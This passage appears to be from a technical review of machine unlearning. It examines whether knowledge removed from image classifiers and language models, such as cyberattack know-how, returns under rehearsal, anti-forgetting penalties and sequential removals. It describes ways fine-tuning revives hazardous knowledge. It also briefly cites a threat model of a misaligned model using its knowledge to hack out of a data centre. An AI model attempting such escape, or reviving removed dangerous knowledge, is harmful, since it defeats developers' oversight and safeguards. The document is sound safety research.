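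This does not work every time. If the shift had been (−3, 4), the error on A would have grown from 1.4 to 3.2. But the squared error averaged over the two cases falls from about 13.5 to 10.2. In both cases, relearning B moves the weights closer to where they were when the network had all its knowledge, reducing the distance from 5 to 4.

Deeb and Roger's relearning test uses the 1987 researchers' design to detect memories instead of repairing them, with T in place of B and V in place of A. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) also found that deliberately erased knowledge came back in small networks, even when the new training data was unrelated to it, because the networks tended to return to their original way of encoding it. The paper leaves open why the networks return to that encoding and whether large models behave the same way.

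Language models that seem to have suffered catastrophic forgetting also retain much of what they learned. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that when a model's score falls, it has often kept the knowledge but lost its "task alignment", its readiness to apply that knowledge to the task. The first steps of training on a new task can be enough to disrupt this alignment. Freezing the lower layers greatly reduced the drop in performance in four continual-learning settings, which is consistent with most of the problem arising nearer the output. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) adds that this alignment may affect only the first few tokens of an answer, so retraining the output layers alone can repair it.

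In continual learning too, a low score can therefore mean that a skill is gone or only hidden, as *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out. If the forgetting is shallow, a few examples may restore the skill, which helps a developer who wants it back but is a problem for one who wants to remove it. Whether or not the forgetting is intended, gradient descent changes whatever lowers the loss soonest, and disrupting access to knowledge is apparently often easier than erasing it.

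### When is hiding enough?

A developer who keeps the weights private might not need to remove anything from them. Bae, Lee and Yang (2026), in *CURaTE*, distinguish "parametric" unlearning, which changes the weights, from "behavioural" unlearning, which only has to stop the model from giving out certain information. Their own method is behavioural and leaves the language model alone. A small separate model U turns each request to forget, f_i, into a list of numbers and stores it. When a user sends a prompt p, the system compares it with all the stored requests:

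$$s_{\max} = \max_i \cos\big(U(p),\, U(f_i)\big)$$

If s_max reaches a threshold δ, the user gets a refusal such as "I don't know". Otherwise the language model answers as usual. Before release, Bae and colleagues train U on pairs of questions so that it places paraphrases close together and questions that only look alike far apart. A new request takes effect as soon as U stores it.

They tested the system on a series of requests, such as withdrawing details about thirty real people over ten rounds, or whole school subjects one after another. They report better forgetting than methods that change the weights, and almost no loss of other knowledge. The second result is almost inevitable because the system leaves the weights unchanged, so the only harm is refusing questions the model should have answered.

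A filter of this kind also lets the company with the coding assistant keep using any anti-forgetting method, because there is no removal for the method to obstruct. The monthly updates can't weaken the filter, as they might weaken removal by RMU or NPO, because the filter is not part of the model being updated. For the same reason, customers can't weaken it by fine-tuning the assistant through the company's own service.

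The weak point is the comparison with stored requests. Bae and colleagues tested paraphrases, which are a milder test than prompts that another model rewrites until one works. Knowledge of how to carry out a cyberattack is also much harder to express as a list of requests than facts about thirty people. A threshold strict enough to catch most attacks would probably also block many legitimate security questions.

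Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, argues the opposite, including for hosted models. He starts from his experiments with Deeb, after which he described current methods as "much closer to refusal training than to information removal". He shares Li and colleagues' concern about jailbreaks, but he also worries about a future model that works against its developers. Filtering users' prompts would do little to stop such a model from using its own knowledge while it carries out some other task. Roger would therefore remove virology, facts about the model's own situation, and known software vulnerabilities, except from models that work on security. He argues that a model would find it hard to hack its way out of a data centre if 90% of the vulnerabilities it knew were fake and it could not tell which.

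Removal has limits even if it works perfectly. Roger accepts that it cannot help where a student and a criminal need the same knowledge. A model could also read the missing information in a prompt or, as Barez and colleagues feared, work it out again. Roger expects both problems to grow as models improve.

An external filter like CURaTE is useless once other people have the weights, whether published or stolen, because whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. Knowledge hidden inside the weights is only slightly safer, since fine-tuning can recover it with just the unlearned model and a little data. Resetting neurons to their old values is not much of a threat, because it takes a copy of the original model, and anyone who has one doesn't need to attack the unlearned version. When others have the weights, the information therefore has to be gone from them, or never have entered them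 because the developer filtered the training data.

It is harder to say how thoroughly the knowledge must be removed. A commenter on Roger's post imagined removing everything about Harry Potter from a model, and nothing else. The gap might itself reveal what was missing, so that a few examples would let the model recover the rest. The model would then fail a relearning test even though none of the knowledge had remained. Roger replied that such a gap might be just as useful to an attacker, or to a misaligned model that noticed it. For instance, if someone replaced every fact with its opposite, a reader who spotted the pattern could recover the facts by reversing the answers.

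## Do staying close to the original model and rehearsing harmless data bring the knowledge back?

When a developer needs to actually remove knowledge from a model, anti-forgetting methods could hinder the removal and later reverse it. A model with two weights is enough to show both effects.

### Two weights on springs

Suppose the coding assistant uses one weight almost only for writing exploits and another for keeping track of memory in any program. Both start at 0, the forget term pulls them toward 1, and EWC ties them to their old values with strength 10. By the earlier spring formula, each weight settles at 1/(1 + 10F), where F is its importance on ordinary programming tasks. If F is 0.01 for the exploit weight and 1 for the memory weight, the exploit weight moves 0.91 of the way to its target and the memory weight moves 0.09. The penalty therefore shields dangerous knowledge only where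 that knowledge is entangled with harmless programming, as when both depend on the memory weight.

The engineers can override the EWC penalty. If they make the forget term a hundred times stronger, the memory weight also moves 0.91 of the way, but the loss on ordinary programming, which is roughly ½Fθ², then rises by 0.41 instead of 0.004.

Whether EWC brings the knowledge back depends largely on the data used to compute F. Harmless examples give high importance only to weights that harmless tasks need. If the developer computes F from everything the model knew, the exploit weight gets high importance too. The closest experiment to this example is Heng and Soh's, in which an image generator partly regained the ability to generate airplanes under the strongest EWC penalty.

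### Rehearsal pulls on the same weights

Now suppose the engineers use no penalty and both weights reach 1. The company then goes back to training on harmless data, whose loss is lowest at the old values. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, derive how much of an edit survives such training if the model's outputs change linearly with its weights. For a single weight, their result amounts to

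$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{1}{1 + tF}$$

where t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, and F measures how strongly the weight affects predictions on the harmless data. With t = 10, the exploit weight keeps 0.91 of its change and the memory weight keeps 0.09, exactly as with EWC. In this approximation, rehearsal acts like a spring attached to the model from before the removal, even if nobody saved a copy of that model. The formula is also slightly optimistic about important weights. Ordinary gradient descent of that length would take the memory weight almost all the way back to 0.

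Fazel and colleagues tested the idea on knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. These embeddings store a list of numbers for every person, place or thing, and score a possible fact using the numbers of the two things it connects. Removing a fact changes those numbers, which also disturbs other true facts about the same things. Later training on true facts repairs this damage by moving the numbers back, which also restores the removed fact.

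Facts in a graph help to predict one another, so even a system that never saw the removed facts can partly infer them. The researchers therefore retrained a system without those facts, gave it the same later training, and counted only the amount by which the unlearned system's recovery exceeded the retrained system's. On a graph of 14,541 entities, a system that had unlearned facts with an existing method called GraphDPO recovered 76% of the erased knowledge by this measure. That was the worst result among 48 training settings, and some of the later training used true facts that were new to the system, so it was not pure rehearsal.

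One of their results goes against the simplest version of the conflict. Their own unlearning method includes a penalty that keeps the scores of retained facts close to their old values, and when they left it out, more of the removed knowledge came back. With the penalty, the removal did less damage to harmless facts, so later training had less to repair. A retain penalty can therefore make knowledge harder to remove but also help the removal last.

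### Pictures that came back

The clearest demonstration that harmless data alone can bring back forgotten knowledge comes from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on CIFAR-10, then used a range of methods to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a network can usually classify an ordinary airplane picture correctly even if it wasn't trained on it. A network retrained without the unusual pictures classified slightly less than half of them correctly.

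Several methods brought the unlearned network down to about the same level. The researchers then trained it for ten passes on the retain set, which contained none of the 500 forgotten pictures. With three of the methods, accuracy on those pictures rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. The retrained network's accuracy did not change, which rules out ordinary generalisation as the cause of the rise.

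A common privacy test had not revealed the problem. The test predicts whether a picture was in the training data, and it scored 51.6% on a network unlearned with SCRUB, one of the three methods that failed. Random guessing would score 50%.

Pictures that were new to the network revived somewhat less of the removed knowledge than the retain set did. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that examples from the original training are especially good at bringing back what was learned alongside them. A developer would normally keep such examples for replay.

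They also looked for something that would predict which removals last. The straight-line distance between all the weights before and after unlearning worked fairly well, and the networks whose weights had moved least recovered almost everything. To test whether distance mattered, they tried to increase it. One method added random noise to every weight and then trained on the retain set. Another, an existing method, trained on the retain set with strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten pictures before and after rehearsal on the retain set alone.

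| Unlearning | Before rehearsal | After rehearsal | Ordinary test pictures, after rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 50 passes | 60.0% | 82.2% | 93.1% |
| Weight decay, 100 passes | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Noise, 1 pass | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Noise, 100 passes | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

Assuming the retrained network scores about 50% and the original 100%, roughly a third of the memory survived 100 passes with weight decay and a sixth survived the noise. The noise lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about three percentage points. The methods that best resisted recovery generally had the lowest test accuracy.

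Weight decay also complicates the idea that training on harmless data always revives removed knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues found that training on the same retain set that had brought the pictures back could make the network forget them if something kept pushing the weights away from their old values. Without that push, the training did not remove the pictures at all. This supports both halves of the conflict, at least in a small network with about 11 million weights. But recognising an odd picture of an airplane is very different from knowing how to attack a computer, and pushing the weights away was not reliable either. A method that directly maximises the distance from the old weights stopped working when the researchers moved to a network twice as large without adjusting the settings.

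### Rehearsal in language models

Earlier tests had restored knowledge of hazardous biology in language models by training them on harmless biology papers, but they had no comparison model that was never trained on the subject. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) included one in *Distance Is Not Enough*, which used TOFU and gave each unlearned model one pass over the retain set. The table shows extraction strength for the forgotten authors, averaged over removals of 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. The last column is a combined score for the knowledge the 1-billion-weight model should retain. The two pruning methods set selected weights to zero, and the researchers developed one of them, forget-retain pruning.

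| Method | Llama 1B: forgotten authors | Llama 3B: forgotten authors | Llama 1B: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without them | 0.064 → 0.063 | 0.064 → 0.071 | 0.596 → 0.597 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 → 0.284 | 0.120 → 0.331 | 0.199 → 0.598 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 → 0.256 | 0.195 → 0.380 | 0.498 → 0.602 |
| NPO | 0.126 → 0.215 | 0.082 → 0.108 | 0.487 → 0.603 |
| RMU | 0.105 → 0.412 | 0.054 → 0.123 | 0.561 → 0.602 |
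| Selective pruning | 0.124 → 0.171 | 0.187 → 0.299 | 0.486 → 0.521 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 0.055 → 0.079 | 0.068 → 0.096 | 0.384 → 0.464 |

Rehearsal alone roughly quadrupled the RMU figure on the smaller model, but this was only a partial recovery. It did not change the retrained model's figure. When the training also included the forget set, the RMU figure reached 0.742. The retrained model reached 0.071 after the same training, so one pass taught it almost nothing about the authors, and the rise under RMU must have come mostly from old knowledge.

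Gradient ascent fits the spring analogy. It had ruined the smaller model's general ability, and as rehearsal repaired that ability, the model's knowledge of the authors returned too. RMU fits less well, because it had done little general damage, yet more of the knowledge came back than with any other method.

RMU's results also vary widely. On the 3-billion-weight model, almost all of the rise came from the smallest removal, where extraction strength went from 0.075 to 0.237. In the larger removals, it rose by only about 0.02. Chen and colleagues also tested another RMU version of the smaller model, unlearned on the same tenth of the authors. Rehearsal raised its extraction strength from 0.035 to 0.039, whereas the version in the table had gone from 0.056 to 0.291. The two had lost similar amounts of general ability, so collateral damage does not explain the difference. The resistant version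 still contained the knowledge, since adding the forget set to the training raised its extraction strength to 0.461. Rehearsal therefore can revive knowledge but does not always do so, and a model that passes a test with harmless data may fail a harder test.

For the company with the coding assistant, WMDP's cybersecurity questions matter more than questions about invented authors. On Qwen2.5-14B, RMU reduced accuracy on them from 58.3% to 47.9%, and one pass over the retain set raised it to 55.2%, recovering about 70% of the loss. RMU worked much better on Zephyr-7B, cutting accuracy from 44.6% to 27.0%, but the same kind of rehearsal restored it to 42.4%. The original Zephyr scored 43.0% after that training, so hardly any of the removal was left. The test did not include a model that had never been taught the material, but the original models did not improve with the training, which suggests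 that it was not teaching them new answers.

### How far the weights move, or which ones?

Chen and colleagues accept that removals are fragile but doubt that distance is the reason. A model can move a long way by changing the wrong weights. They propose a different measure, the forget-retain alignment gap. It starts by scoring how much each weight matters for the forget set compared with the retain set. In a layer of a language model, weight W_ij multiplies the signal arriving on input j. If that signal has average strength x_j^f on the forget set and x_j^r on the retain set, the two importance scores are

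$$\mathcal{F}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\, \frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\, \frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With D as the list of squared changes to the weights, the gap is

$$\cos(\mathcal{F}, D) - \cos(\mathcal{R}, D)$$

In an example with two weights of size 1, the first has a signal of 2 on the forget set and 0.5 on the retain set, and the second has the reverse. Their forget scores are 4 and 0.25, and their retain scores are 0.25 and 4. The gap is about 0.94 if only the first weight changes, which matters more for the forget set, and 0 if both change equally, however large the change.

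Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation with the amount of knowledge regained was −0.78 for this gap and −0.36 for distance. A value of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery. Without the models made by the researchers' own pruning method, the figures were −0.74 and −0.10, so the gap's advantage doesn't come only from that method. However, these correlations come from training on the forget and retain sets together, so they do not directly show what predicts recovery from rehearsal. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the gap distinguishes pruning from ordinary unlearning much better than it ranks ordinary methods.

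Two pruning methods moved the weights almost equally far (86 and 89 units), but extraction strength rose by 0.173 with the less selective method and by 0.079 with the more selective one, so distance cannot account for the difference.

They also added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B until its weights had moved almost as far as pruning moved them. The noise alone lowered its cybersecurity score only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so there was almost nothing for further training to recover. This is a good argument against using distance alone as a safety score, but it does not contradict the result with image classifiers, where noise followed by training on the retain set did make the network forget. Moving the weights far from the original may help once a method has removed knowledge, but it does not show that the method has removed any.

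### Weights that harmless data leaves alone

The argument for selecting weights rests on how gradient descent updates a layer. If the layer's output i is the sum of W_ij x_j over all inputs, the gradient for one weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}\, x_j$$

When the signal x_j is zero on every harmless example, the gradient for W_ij is also zero, so rehearsal never reverses any change the removal made to that weight. Training on the forget set makes x_j nonzero, so this kind of removal resists rehearsal better than it resists deliberate relearning.

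The same reasoning applies to EWC. Fisher information is an average of squared gradients, so a weight that gets no gradient from harmless data has zero importance, and EWC does not penalize changes to it. If dangerous knowledge were stored entirely in such weights, a developer could remove it without interference from either method.

Forget-retain pruning puts this into practice by zeroing 3% of the weights in the layers it edits, choosing weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Rehearsal brought back little of the knowledge, as the table shows. On Qwen2.5-14B, the cybersecurity score fell slightly during rehearsal, from 42.9% to 41.7%.

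But the method severely damaged general ability. The smaller Llama scored 0.384, compared with 0.596 for the retrained model. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 78.8% to 66.8%, and the pruned model kept more than half of its above-chance performance on the cybersecurity questions. Chen and colleagues point out that nearly every weight matters somewhat to both kinds of data. If exploits had weights of their own, removing those weights would have done almost no damage. The damage alone does not explain the method's resistance, since pruned models also regained much less than RMU models in tests that held general ability roughly equal.

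Fazel and colleagues tried a related restriction on the knowledge graph, confining the removal to directions that the retained facts do not use, much as A-GEM projects away conflicting gradients. This cut the excess recovery by 37%. New facts about the same things still used some of the edited directions, so avoiding the directions that current data uses does not fully protect the removal from training on later data.

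It is uncertain whether EWC's importance values identify the right weights in a language model. When Chen and colleagues replaced signal strength with Fisher information in their measure, the correlation with recovery was +0.57, the wrong sign. Although they tested only fifteen models, this result is a reason not to treat the two-weight example as a prediction about language models. EWC also protected refusals inconsistently, and it might protect dangerous knowledge just as inconsistently.

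Experiments that change entanglement also suggest that it causes the trouble. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, measured entanglement in the hidden states rather than the weights, as the overlap between hidden states for forget data and for retain data. They added a training term that pulls paraphrases of the same forget example together and pushes them away from retain examples. In one test on news articles, it reduced the measured overlap by 88%. Unlearning improved in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark, and the removed knowledge became harder to recover by retraining. Separating the hidden states before unlearning also helped an unmodified ordinary method. Because the separation came first, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation between overlap and difficulty would be.

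A retain set close to the target does not necessarily stop the model from forgetting the target either. Peleg and colleagues trained a Llama model to forget the Challenger disaster, using questions that separated it from neighbouring facts much more finely than an older dataset did. With gradient difference, the share of target facts that at least one question could draw out fell from 16% with the older dataset to 4% with the new one, while accuracy on what the model should remember rose from 23.8% to 45.2%. Some of the better forgetting probably came from the new dataset's more varied questions about the target. RMU did not benefit from the new dataset, and every target fact could still be drawn out by at least one question.

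### The form of harmless data

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a problem with trying to avoid reviving dangerous knowledge by leaving related subjects out of the replay store. The researchers made Llama-2-7B forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. They then compared further training on two kinds of data: other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, and retain-set questions asking for the full names of different authors.

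With all three unlearning methods, questions about other authors brought back more of the missing names than questions about the forgotten authors did. With SCRUB, questions about other authors restored the names completely. After fifty steps of gradient ascent, questions about the forgotten authors brought back nothing, while questions about other authors' names worked within a few steps.

Names are a small part of an answer such as "The full name of the author is ...". Yoon and colleagues measured the loss separately on the names and on the standard wording around them, and found that unlearning had suppressed the wording more. Training on any question of the same form restores that wording, and the name returns with it. Gradients from name questions about other authors pointed in much the same direction as those from the forgotten questions, which supports this account. When the researchers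 paraphrased the forget set before unlearning, so that the questions no longer shared a pattern, fifty steps of unlearning were enough to prevent the names from returning.

TOFU probably exaggerates the effect because its questions are so uniform. A replay store of varied code would not match the wording of a cyberattack so closely. Still, the finding may help explain why school maths problems in question-and-answer form restored biology scores on WMDP. A developer who screens replay data only by subject could miss data whose form revives knowledge.

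### Monthly replay

Replay after a removal and relearning from retain data are the same operation, since both continue training the unlearned model on retain data with the ordinary loss. They differ only in their purpose and in the amount of retain data. In the experiments with invented authors, the model trained only on retain data, and used the whole set. A company would mix a small set of old examples into its new training data, like the 5% that Alssum and colleagues used to preserve refusals. One update of that kind might bring back very little of the removed knowledge.

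However, the effect of replay accumulates over repeated updates. Suppose each month's replay has t = 0.1 in the formula for the surviving share. The memory weight, with F = 1, keeps 0.91 of its change after one month but only 0.32 after twelve. The exploit weight still keeps 0.99 after twelve months. Nobody has measured t for a company's updates, and the new tasks mixed in with the replay would also move the weights.

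There is stronger evidence that rehearsal brings knowledge back than that staying close to the original model does. Rehearsal revived removed material in image classifiers and language models but not in a retrained model, although the size of the effect varied greatly between methods and even between runs. Distance from the original weights predicted recovery well in small image classifiers but poorly in language models. None of these experiments applied EWC, LwF or DER to a language model after unlearning, so the claim that those methods would restore dangerous knowledge is still inferred from their formulas. The same formulas imply that using a reference model saved after the removal would help keep the knowledge from returning.

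## What happens when learning and removal alternate?

After removing knowledge, the company with the coding assistant goes back to monthly updates, and it may find more to remove a year later. Most anti-forgetting methods compare the model with something saved earlier, so their effect on a removal depends on whether the company saved it before or after the removal.

### The date on the reference model

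In the two-weight model, suppose a removal has moved both weights from 0 to 1. If the company then resumes EWC with a reference saved before the removal, the EWC penalty pulls both weights back towards 0. Assuming the new data pulls on neither weight, each training step of size η multiplies a weight's distance from 0 by 1 − ηλF. With λ = 10 and η = 0.01, twenty steps leave the memory weight (F = 1) at 0.12 and the exploit weight (F = 0.01) at 0.98.

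If the company saves a new reference straight after the removal, the springs pull towards 1 and resist whatever would undo it. Suppose the company also replays harmless data, whose loss is ½Fθ². Each weight then settles where

$$\tfrac{1}{2}F\theta^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}F(\theta - 1)^2$$

is lowest, which is at λ/(1 + λ), or 0.91. F cancels out because the weights that harmless data pulls hardest also have the stiffest springs. The drawback is that EWC now protects the removal's accidental damage to memory tracking just as firmly.

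Developers often move the reference forward with each update. The general penalty in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022) holds the model to its state just before the current task. The first update after a removal therefore uses the unlearned model as its reference, but the reference drifts with each later update. In the example, each month's training would keep 0.91 of what the previous month left, so only 0.32 of the removal would remain after a year. A reference fixed just after the removal would still keep 0.91 of the removal, though it would also make new tasks harder to learn. Alssum and colleagues used a fixed reference, the safety-trained model. If a company saved such a model before a removal and kept using it to preserve refusals, it would also pull the model back toward the hazardous knowledge.

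The same reasoning applies to the other methods:

| Method | Saved before the removal | Saved after the removal |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Pulls weights back to their old values, most strongly where importance is high | Holds weights where the removal left them, damage included |
| LwF | Restores the old outputs on the new training data (or the old hidden states, in Alssum and colleagues' version) | Keeps the unlearned model's outputs or hidden states on that data |
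| DER | Restores the old outputs on stored prompts, including any hazardous ones | Keeps the unlearned model's outputs on those prompts |
| Plain replay | Trains on the old text and can revive knowledge through shared weights | Has the same effect if the text is the same |

Plain replay differs from the other methods because it stores correct answers instead of a model's outputs. After the removal, the company can delete hazardous examples from the store or add refusals to it, but the harmless code stays the same, so saving it again changes nothing.

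DER needs more care than the table suggests, because it stores each prompt with logits from the model at the time. If the logits for the harmless prompts predate unlearning, the company would have to delete the hazardous prompts and also run the unlearned model on the rest to replace their logits. A similar problem could affect *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* (2025), which resets the weights of a removed task and then uses replay or DER++ to retrain the ones that later tasks share. If the saved logits predate the reset, retraining teaches the network to match the outputs of one that still had the removed task.

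*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses the previous model as a teacher during a removal, but only on retained data. The teacher therefore never supplies answers for the forget set, though it could still restore some of the removed material through shared weights.

No experiment seems to have compared references taken before and after a removal in a language model, so the table's claims about language models are inferences.

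### Image classifiers that learn and unlearn

The closest experiment is by Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*. They split TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, into twenty tasks of ten classes each. A network then learned and unlearned tasks in a random order. They used DER++, which replays stored examples, to prevent forgetting, and one of six existing methods to remove tasks. After each removal, they deleted that task's stored examples.

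They followed one task through the whole sequence. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the network unlearned a different task, then partly recovered at the next learning step, because the store still held its examples. After the network unlearned the task itself, accuracy stayed low through several more removals but rose again when the network learned a run of new tasks, even though the store no longer held any of the task's data. This second recovery is more worrying, and it happened with every method except SCRUB, which had ruined the network.

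Adhikari and colleagues attribute the recovery to the similarity between the new tasks and the old one. DER++ could also have contributed, because the examples left in its store carried logits. If those logits were recorded before the removal, the experiment belongs in the "before" column. Repeating it with logits recorded after the removal would distinguish between the two explanations.

The average "relapse" figures are less informative than this one trajectory, because they measure how much accuracy changed after a removal, but not whether it rose or fell. One method, BadTeacher, had a relapse figure of 30.5 points on a set of scrambled handwritten digits. Its final accuracy on the removed tasks was 10.2%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy cannot have risen by more than its final value, so at least 20 of the 30.5 points came from further forgetting.

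The paper's own method, UnCLe, trains a second network to generate a separate set of weights for each task. To remove a task, it trains this generator to output random noise in place of that task's weights. When the generator learns a new task, a penalty keeps its output for every earlier task close to what it was just before. For a removed task, that output is noise, so as the formula is written, the anti-forgetting penalty protects the removal. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the accuracy of removed tasks changed by only 0.5 points afterwards. This agrees with the "after" column, but having separate weights for each task would also help keep removed tasks removed, and a language model has no separate weights for attack and defence.

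### Removing one thing after another

Repeated removals cause problems even without learning in between. Qiu and colleagues (2025) judged that unlearning methods were not ready for sequential requests. The longest test so far, in *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), runs to 300 requests. After 25 removals by gradient ascent, a Llama-3-8B model that had handled a single removal had lost much of its knowledge of both the forget set and the retain set.

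The FIT method handles each unlearning request in three steps. It first discards passages that closely resemble earlier requests, unless leaving them out noticeably changes the model's loss. It then measures how sensitive the loss is to the remaining text, and uses a harsh unlearning method where sensitivity is low and a gentler one, NPO with output matching, where it is high. Finally, it switches off each layer in turn and trains only the quarter of the layers whose absence changes the loss most.

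Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented personal details, copyrighted-style text and harmful content such as rumours, then removed part of it. Their forgetting score is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \left|\frac{F}{F_{retain}} - 1\right|\right)$$

where F combines three measures of how well the model reproduces the forget set, and F_retain is the same figure for a model fine-tuned only on the retain data. A score of 1 means that the two models match. The retention score works the same way on the retain set. In the table, each pair gives forgetting and then retention for Llama-3-8B. O³ is an earlier method that puts each removal into a small add-on to the frozen model.

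| Method | After 60 requests | After 300 requests | MMLU after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 24.4% |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.55 / 0.48 | 62.2% |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 58.4% |
| NPO with output matching | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 61.2% |
| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 62.2% |
| O³ | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.63 | n/a |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 65.6% |

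FIT performed best as requests accumulated, and its MMLU score stayed within half a point of the comparison model's 66.0%. Its most important step was choosing the unlearning method separately for each request. Without that step, the forgetting score after 300 requests fell to 0.14. On the larger Qwen3-14B, FIT scored only slightly higher than O³ on forgetting (0.89 against 0.86).

Gradient difference is the exception in the table, because it had collapsed after 60 requests and then improved. Every request also trains the model on retain data, which apparently repaired it. Earlier experiments found that such repairs can also restore removed knowledge. This score cannot show whether that happened here, because it falls whether the model knows too much or too little about the forget set, and because Xu and colleagues give one figure per stage instead of tracking individual requests.

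They did check whether knowledge returned after the last removal, by fine-tuning on retain data, on unrelated data and on a mixture, and by compressing the weights to four bits each. FIT scored highest after the mixture and the compression, and about as well as its rivals in the other two tests. They did not test fine-tuning on the forget set because they considered it unrealistic for an attacker to have that data. This assumption is reasonable for private details, but anyone can find texts about hacking.

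ALKN, from Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, starts from a different way of unlearning. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, so that the copy knows the material even better, and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \lambda(\theta_{ft} - \theta_{t-1})$$

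where θ_ft is the fine-tuned copy and λ sets the strength of the removal. The difference in brackets is called a task vector.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues found that one removal can partly carry out the next. Removing some of TOFU's authors made a model less confident about authors not yet removed. Removing those authors at full strength then went too far and damaged the model more than removing them from the original model would have. ALKN therefore reduces the influence of words to which the model already assigns low probability. It also pushes each removal to change different weights, and it trains weights changed by earlier removals more slowly.

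In one experiment, the small model Phi-1.5 had to forget five groups of four authors. Its general ability fell from 0.524 to 0.453 with ALKN, to 0.296 with plain task vectors and to 0.184 with NPO plus retain training. Closely related material was harder to remove without damaging the model. When Llama-2-7B had to forget three Harry Potter books in turn, its score on other text fell from 0.694 to 0.459 with ALKN and to zero with NPO under either of two retain penalties. Material on cyberattacks would overlap at least as much as the books. ALKN's advantage also shrank over longer sequences. After 300 requests in the FIT experiment, it did barely better than NPO with output matching.

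### Do earlier removals come undone?

The main ALKN results score each group of authors only once, so they cannot show whether knowledge of the first group later returned. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) calls such a return "forgetting reversal". It suggests that later removals shift a classifier's decision boundaries, which can make the classifier recognise forgotten examples again.

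Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CATA*, did check whether earlier removals lasted through later ones. They removed five ImageNet classes in turn from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and tested all five after every step. Their method also uses task vectors, but computes each from the original model and then combines them. For each weight, it finds whether the removals would raise or lower it more overall, discards changes in the opposite direction, and averages the rest.

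The original model recognised 64% of the pictures in the class removed first. With a plain average of the task vectors, accuracy on that class fell to 0% and stayed there for two more removals, then rose to 4% and later 16%. With CATA, it stayed at 0% throughout. When CATA was used on a larger version of CLIP, accuracy on one removed class rose from 0% to 8%.

Lin and colleagues attribute the return to removals that cancel each other out. If three removals would change a weight by −0.6, −0.4 and +0.5, a plain average moves it by −0.17, while CATA drops the +0.5 and moves it by −0.5. But dilution by removals that leave a weight unchanged could matter just as much. If only one of five removals changes a weight, by −1, a plain average moves it by −0.2, while CATA leaves out the zeros and moves it by the full −1. The comparison between CATA and plain averaging does not separate the two effects.

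Accuracy on a forgotten class can also rise without the network recovering any knowledge of it. With another method, LIP, accuracy on the first forgotten class rose from 0% to 74% by the last step, but accuracy on the retained classes had fallen to 0.01%, so the network was probably giving almost every picture the same label.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning*, suspect instead that in language models, other parts of the network take over the computation that a removal suppressed. Their method, TFR-Net, turns down selected channels (individual outputs of a layer) in LLaMA-7B without changing its weights. It tracks how much each channel has mattered to the removals so far, suppresses those that matter persistently, and partly reopens harmless ones to save capacity.

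The experiment used 20 removal requests of eight examples each. By the last five requests, the channels that had mattered most at the start made up only a small share of the most important ones. The computation may have moved to other channels, but each request also contained different examples, which might rely on different channels anyway. A better test would measure which channels matter for the first request's examples after each later removal.

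The benefit of the running record is also unclear. Without the record, final accuracy on the forgotten material was 4% instead of 0% for arithmetic, 29% instead of 27% for science questions and 59% instead of 55% for yes-or-no questions. Wu and colleagues used 100 examples per test, so differences this small could be chance. On TOFU, their method reduced two measures of privacy leakage by only 5% and 3%. The clearest evidence that later removals undo earlier ones therefore comes from image models.

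### One update for learning and unlearning

In *A Unified Gradient-based Framework for Task-agnostic Continual Learning-Unlearning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), learning and removal are two cases of the same update. The target is again a model trained on everything wanted and nothing unwanted. The framework splits a step towards it into four parts, which in simplified form are

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, M \left( \sum_j a_j \nabla \ell_j^{new} - \sum_j b_j \nabla \ell_j^{forget} + \nabla \mathcal{L}^{R} \right)$$

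The first sum trains the model on the new examples, the second makes it unlearn the forget set, and the last term preserves what it learned from the remaining data. M sets how far each weight may move. The objective is continual learning with replay when there is no forget set, and is close to gradient difference when there is no new data.

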